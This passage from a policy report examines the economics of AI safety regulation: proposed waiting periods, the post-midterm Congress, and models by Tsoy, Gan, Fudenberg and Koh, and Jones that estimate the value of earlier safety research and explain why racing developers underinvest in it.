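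Other critics object to the speed limit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses the second complaint, because its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The first complaint is harder to address, because an agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Cato has a similar worry about the accord. Fixed grounds for an extension and a right to appeal would reduce that danger, though appeals would take up some of the agency's time and staff.

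A ban would need many of the same measures as a waiting period. The government would have to define the forbidden capability, detect it before release and see what companies were doing inside their own data centres. Embedded evaluators and compulsory reports on internal models would therefore be useful under either policy.

### Congress after the midterm elections

None of these proposals appears to have become federal law by early December 2026. The Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and will take over in January 2027. If measures such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the proposed ban on superintelligence have not passed when the current Congress ends that month, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

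A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes on AI safety more likely, but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. He has so far preferred voluntary measures, such as the scheme he ordered in June for the government to examine frontier models before their release, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due around the beginning of February, a month into the new Congress.

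The accord's signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress could begin with the parts that the companies have already accepted, such as the external auditor, and add dates, rules on independence, a duty to publish and a penalty, all of which the accord lacks. Such a law would be easier to pass than a waiting period, but it would not stop a developer from using a new model, on the day it finished training, to build the next one.

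## What a month of earlier safety is worth

A 90-day waiting period would reduce developers' sales, and a prize for early safeguards would cost taxpayers money. To judge whether either policy is worthwhile, a government would have to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. Vaccine donors had some guidance from the prices other buyers were already paying for similar vaccines. A month of earlier AI safety has no market price, so economists have tried to estimate its value from how developers compete and from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death.

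### Why earlier safety has no market price

AI safety has no agreed unit that a buyer could count, as a vaccine buyer counts doses. Experts have not settled how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because estimates of current damage already exceeded the lower figure. Preventing a $50 billion loss would therefore count as preventing a catastrophe under the first threshold but not the second.

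The benefits also go to people who haven't paid for them. If a developer protects its model weights from thieves a month sooner, every hospital that a thief might have attacked with the model is safer, but no single hospital has much reason to pay the developer. Successful protection is also hard to notice, because a month without an attack looks the same whether the safeguard stopped one or nobody tried.

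The value is even harder to estimate because a developer has to choose a completion date before it knows when the safeguard will be needed. Suppose it can finish a classifier in either May or June. If the first model able to help someone make a biological weapon arrives in September, finishing in May adds no protection. If that model arrives in May, finishing then prevents a month of exposure.

People also disagree widely about the probability of the worst outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups that answered similar questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50 percent, although people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

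### The safety that customers already pay for

Businesses that build products on an AI model do pay for some safety. Tsoy models a market in which competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots, buy access to one developer's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The developer pays nothing directly, but it can still profit from preventing such mistakes because agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them.

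The agency and the developer bargain over the fee, and the developer's bargaining power determines its share of what the agency gains from using the model. In an invented example, safety training that costs the developer $600,000 would save ten agencies $100,000 each, or $1 million in total, so it is worth doing. But if the developer can capture only 40 percent of the savings, it earns $400,000 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the remaining $200,000, but each one negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges per token, because per-token pricing discourages the agencies from using the model.

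Competition among the agencies can raise or lower total investment in safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which encourages every agency to spend more on safety. But competition also leaves each agency with less business, so each saves less from a safer model, and total investment can fall. When there are already many agencies, adding more raises the total again, because the developer can sell the same improvement to all of them.

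A subsidy may achieve nothing if it goes to the wrong company. Suppose each agency wants protection equivalent to 100 units of safety training. If the developer provides 30 units, the agency adds 70. If a subsidy persuaded the developer to provide 50, the agency would cut its contribution to 50, and the chatbot would be no safer. The government should subsidise the agencies in that case. Once the developer provides so much that the agencies add nothing, only a subsidy to the developer raises the total. Shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer also makes no difference in the model, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees.

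Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid a chatbot that embarrasses it, but not to prevent a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station. Public money is therefore better spent on preventing catastrophes, since developers already earn something from reducing everyday errors.

### Measuring a month in risk

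Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, addresses the catastrophic part and measures the value of a month in risk rather than money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all three.

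The hazard is the risk of a catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet. The total hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. For example, twelve months at 1 percent give a total of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe during that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

Half of the hazard in Gan's main scenario comes from having a powerful model in use, and half from training stronger models whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and its findings continue to protect later models. If developers slow down, they reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer at that level. The value of a month is the net fall in total hazard when development takes one month longer. It would be negative if nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, because the delay would only prolong the exposure.

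In the main scenario, developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, or a total hazard of 1.39. At that speed, the extra knowledge from another month would remove 10.8 percentage points of hazard, and the longer exposure would add back 2.6. After rounding, Gan puts the net value at 8.3 percent a month, which would lower the total hazard by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

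Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, and the other quarter falls in the 15 months before them. A safeguard that halved the hazard for a single month would be worth, on average, about 15 times as much in the later period as in the earlier one.

### Why racing developers turn the month down

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the fall in risk outweighs what the developer gives up. Gan uses "hurdle" for the smallest fall in risk that the developer would accept. An example with invented dollar amounts shows where the hurdle comes from. Three developers each have a business worth $100 billion whoever wins the race, and the winner also gets a prize worth $300 billion. If they are equally likely to win, each developer's stake is worth $200 billion. The prize is half of the industry's total value of $600 billion, so its share of value, *s*, is 0.5.

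Arriving earlier than its rivals improves a developer's chance of winning. The contest's sensitivity to speed, *k*, is 0.075 a month in Gan's main scenario. When the three are level, each month of lead raises a developer's chance by about

0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1.67 percentage points.

That is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its stake. It also receives its money a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25 percent of the stake at a discount rate, *r*, of 0.25 percent a month. The total gain is 2.75 percent.

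Against this gain, the developer counts only the danger to its own stake from its own models, which account for a third of the industry's hazard. If the value of a month is *V*, hurrying by a month costs the developer *V*/3. It will slow down only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 percent. With *N* developers, the condition is

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle,

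*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*.

For three developers, the right side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a rule sets the same pace for everyone, nobody's chance of winning changes, and together the developers take the whole hazard into account. They then accept another month whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25 percent, while the threshold when they race is 33 times as high.

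| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month result involves something close to a ban on capability research. Development still finishes because computing power doubles every six months. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what governments have considered, and it leaves the probability of catastrophe at almost one half.

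One careful developer achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would still use 35 percent of their computing power for research, down from 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would bring.

### How far to trust the 8.3 percent

The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his numbers as an illustrative scenario. He also chose *k*, rather than observing it, so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research. The hurdle therefore had to equal the value of a month at that speed, and its size is not evidence of how real developers weigh risk.

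With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is still 6.9 times what the common rule requires. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of *k* makes the developers settle on 50 percent. At 5 percent, researchers' median estimate, a month at that speed is worth 0.31 percent, slightly more than the common rule requires. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than general forecasts because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. That is reasonable, but a funder can't infer from it how much higher the figure should be.

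The model also counts only the developers' losses from a catastrophe, which are their businesses and the prize, and leaves out other people's deaths. The common rule therefore sets the pace that suits the developers as a group. Counting other people's lives would justify a slower pace, and counting customers' gains from better models a faster one.

### More safety research without a slower race

Funders who can't slow developers down might still pay them to do more safety research. Gan tests this by making every developer use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research, up from 5 percent. The developers respond by raising capability research's share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety research, it would be 4.1 percent.

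A fall of 21 points is large, and the model probably understates it. In the model, developers earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by giving it up. Real developers depend on sales to pay for their research, so they could not stop selling for long.

Better safety methods have a similar drawback. In the model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept using the same share of their computing power for research, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But developers raise that share to 61 percent because racing has become less dangerous, so the probability of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. A prize for a better safety method could therefore lose about a quarter of its benefit.

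Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, which asks companies to audit their safety controls but does not limit their speed. Each company would gain as much as before by hurrying, so the accord does not slow the race in his model. Audits could reduce the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety research, within the limits above. But his model doesn't represent the audits themselves, so it leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a serious fault and the company holds back an AI model as a result, which is one of the main reasons to have an auditor.

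In the model, the race would slow if every developer published its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and all would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals could read them. He also treats the danger as AI systems escaping human control, so his result doesn't count the help that published research might give criminals.

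### What happens when developers can hide their progress

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Otherwise, there is no danger. Companies are "pacing" when they advance exactly as fast as safety.

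Whether the companies slow to the pace of safety depends on the hazard. Suppose that a company advancing at full speed raises its own profit by 80 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 40 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 40 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, that growth halves, so slowing together costs each of them 20 percent a year. A company that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the 80 percent it would have added by racing, or 40 percent a year.

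When the hazard is constant, these two costs mark thresholds at 20 and 40 percent a year. Below 20 percent, pacing cannot last because either company would gain by racing. Above 40 percent, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both racing and pacing can last, and each company's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

Pacing lasts in that middle range because each company knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its newest models until release, because it can then cheat and build a lead before its rival notices. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example, assuming the companies discount future profits at 50 percent a year.

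| Hazard above the safe level, per year | Longest time a company can hide a model before pacing breaks down |
|---|---|
| 15% | Pacing fails even with almost no delay |
| 22% | About 4 months |
| 30% | About 2 years |
| 40% or more | No limit |

A month of earlier disclosure can be worth a great deal or nothing. At a hazard of 22 percent, both companies could stop racing if the time that models stay hidden fell from five months to three, but not if it fell from nine months to seven. Embedded evaluators and compulsory reports on internal models could shorten the time that models stay hidden, which would make them useful even if they never found a fault.

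The two models also predict different effects from better safety research. In Gan's model, developers race harder when safety research becomes more productive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by staying level with safety. If safety in the example advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 10 and 20 percent a year. A funder therefore has more reason to expect lasting benefits from safety research if developers can see what their rivals are doing.

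### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Neither model includes a dollar value for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives one from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. By that measure, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people.

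His basic formula is

*g*/(1 − *g*) = *e* × *d* × *v*,

where *g* is the share of GDP to spend each year on reducing the risk. The effectiveness of spending, *e*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk of extinction is *d*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With *e* at 0.01 and *d* at 1 percent, the right side is

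0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

which implies spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

Jones considers these inputs cautious. In his full model, the danger arrives once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The table changes one input at a time.

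| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 2%, not 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
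| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best spending can fall to nothing because the first dollar has to achieve more than it costs. Jones finds that this happens roughly when

*f* × *T* × *w* < 1.

Here *f* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *w* is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is ten times smaller, *w* falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so no spending is worthwhile. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

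The weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. Economists have long studied what people pay to avoid a risk of death, but Jones has no data on how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so he tries a wide range of values. Safety researchers might not be able to use anything like 15.8 percent of GDP productively. His estimate is better evidence that society underspends on safety than that any particular budget is right. It also gives a yearly amount, not the value to a funder of getting a safeguard in May instead of June.

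### One month in dollars

Gan's and Jones's figures together give a rough estimate of what a month of earlier safety research is worth. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research adds enough knowledge to reduce all later hazard by about 8 percent. If the whole industry had started safety research a month earlier, and AI capabilities had still arrived on the same dates, the total hazard would therefore be about 8 percent lower.

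Putting a dollar value on the extra month requires assuming the probability of a catastrophe without it and the size of the loss. The table applies the same 8 percent cut to probabilities of 75 percent and 5 percent. For the loss, it uses either $100 billion, which is the experts' threshold for a catastrophe, or the deaths of everyone in a country of 300 million people, valued at $10 million each.

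| Loss in a catastrophe | Probability falls from 75% to 72% | Probability falls from 5% to 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in damage | $3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 300 million deaths | $91 trillion | $12 trillion |

The highest value is more than 200,000 times the lowest. The choice of loss changes the value by a factor of 30,000, and the choice of probability by a factor of seven to eight. Agreeing on which disasters a programme is meant to prevent would therefore narrow the range far more than a better forecast of their probability.

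The highest figure is more than three times what such a country produces in a year at the US level of output per head, so nobody could pay it. The $10 million value of a life works for small risks, which people give up a small part of their income to reduce. Jones's full model avoids the problem by making each further dollar harder to give up as people become poorer. The table also assumes that developers would not speed up in response to the extra safety, although they do in Gan's model.

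### Whether a payer needs the value or the cost

A funder has to pay only enough to make the developer act, which can be less than the safeguard is worth, and it needs to know only that the benefit is larger than the payment. In the earlier example of a safeguard that cost $200 million, the developer needed $150 million in rewards and avoided penalties to act a month early. If the safeguard provided all the benefit in the table, even the lowest value, $400 million, would justify the payment, and the funder could ignore the argument about trillions.

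One safeguard at one developer would provide only part of that benefit. If it provided a tenth, the lowest value would be $40 million, and the payment would not be worth making under that pair of assumptions, but it would be under the other three pairs. The funder would then have to decide which assumptions to believe.

Developers' costs are easier to estimate than the value of preventing a catastrophe, but developers have reasons to exaggerate them. The ZEW researchers tried to overcome this problem with their survey. A developer's cost also depends on what its rivals do. In the earlier example, a developer with a $200 billion stake gives up 2.75 percent of it, or $5.5 billion, if it alone delays its models by a month. If all three developers delay together, each gives up only 0.25 percent, or $500 million. Both figures leave out what the developer gains from lower risk. A government that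 wants a delay would therefore spend much less compensating developers under a rule that binds them all than paying them one at a time.

A government deciding how much safety to require or fund has to judge what that safety is worth. To choose between a waiting period of 60 days and one of 90, it would have to judge whether the last 30 days remove enough risk to justify the longer delay. It would have to make a similar judgment to divide a budget between AI safety and, say, preparing for pandemics.

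Choosing between two AI safety projects is easier, because the funder can compare how much hazard each removes per dollar. If both reduce the chance of the same catastrophe, the disputed value of a life doesn't affect which project ranks higher. The funder would still need evidence of how much each project reduces the hazard, an amount that Gan and Jones both had to assume.
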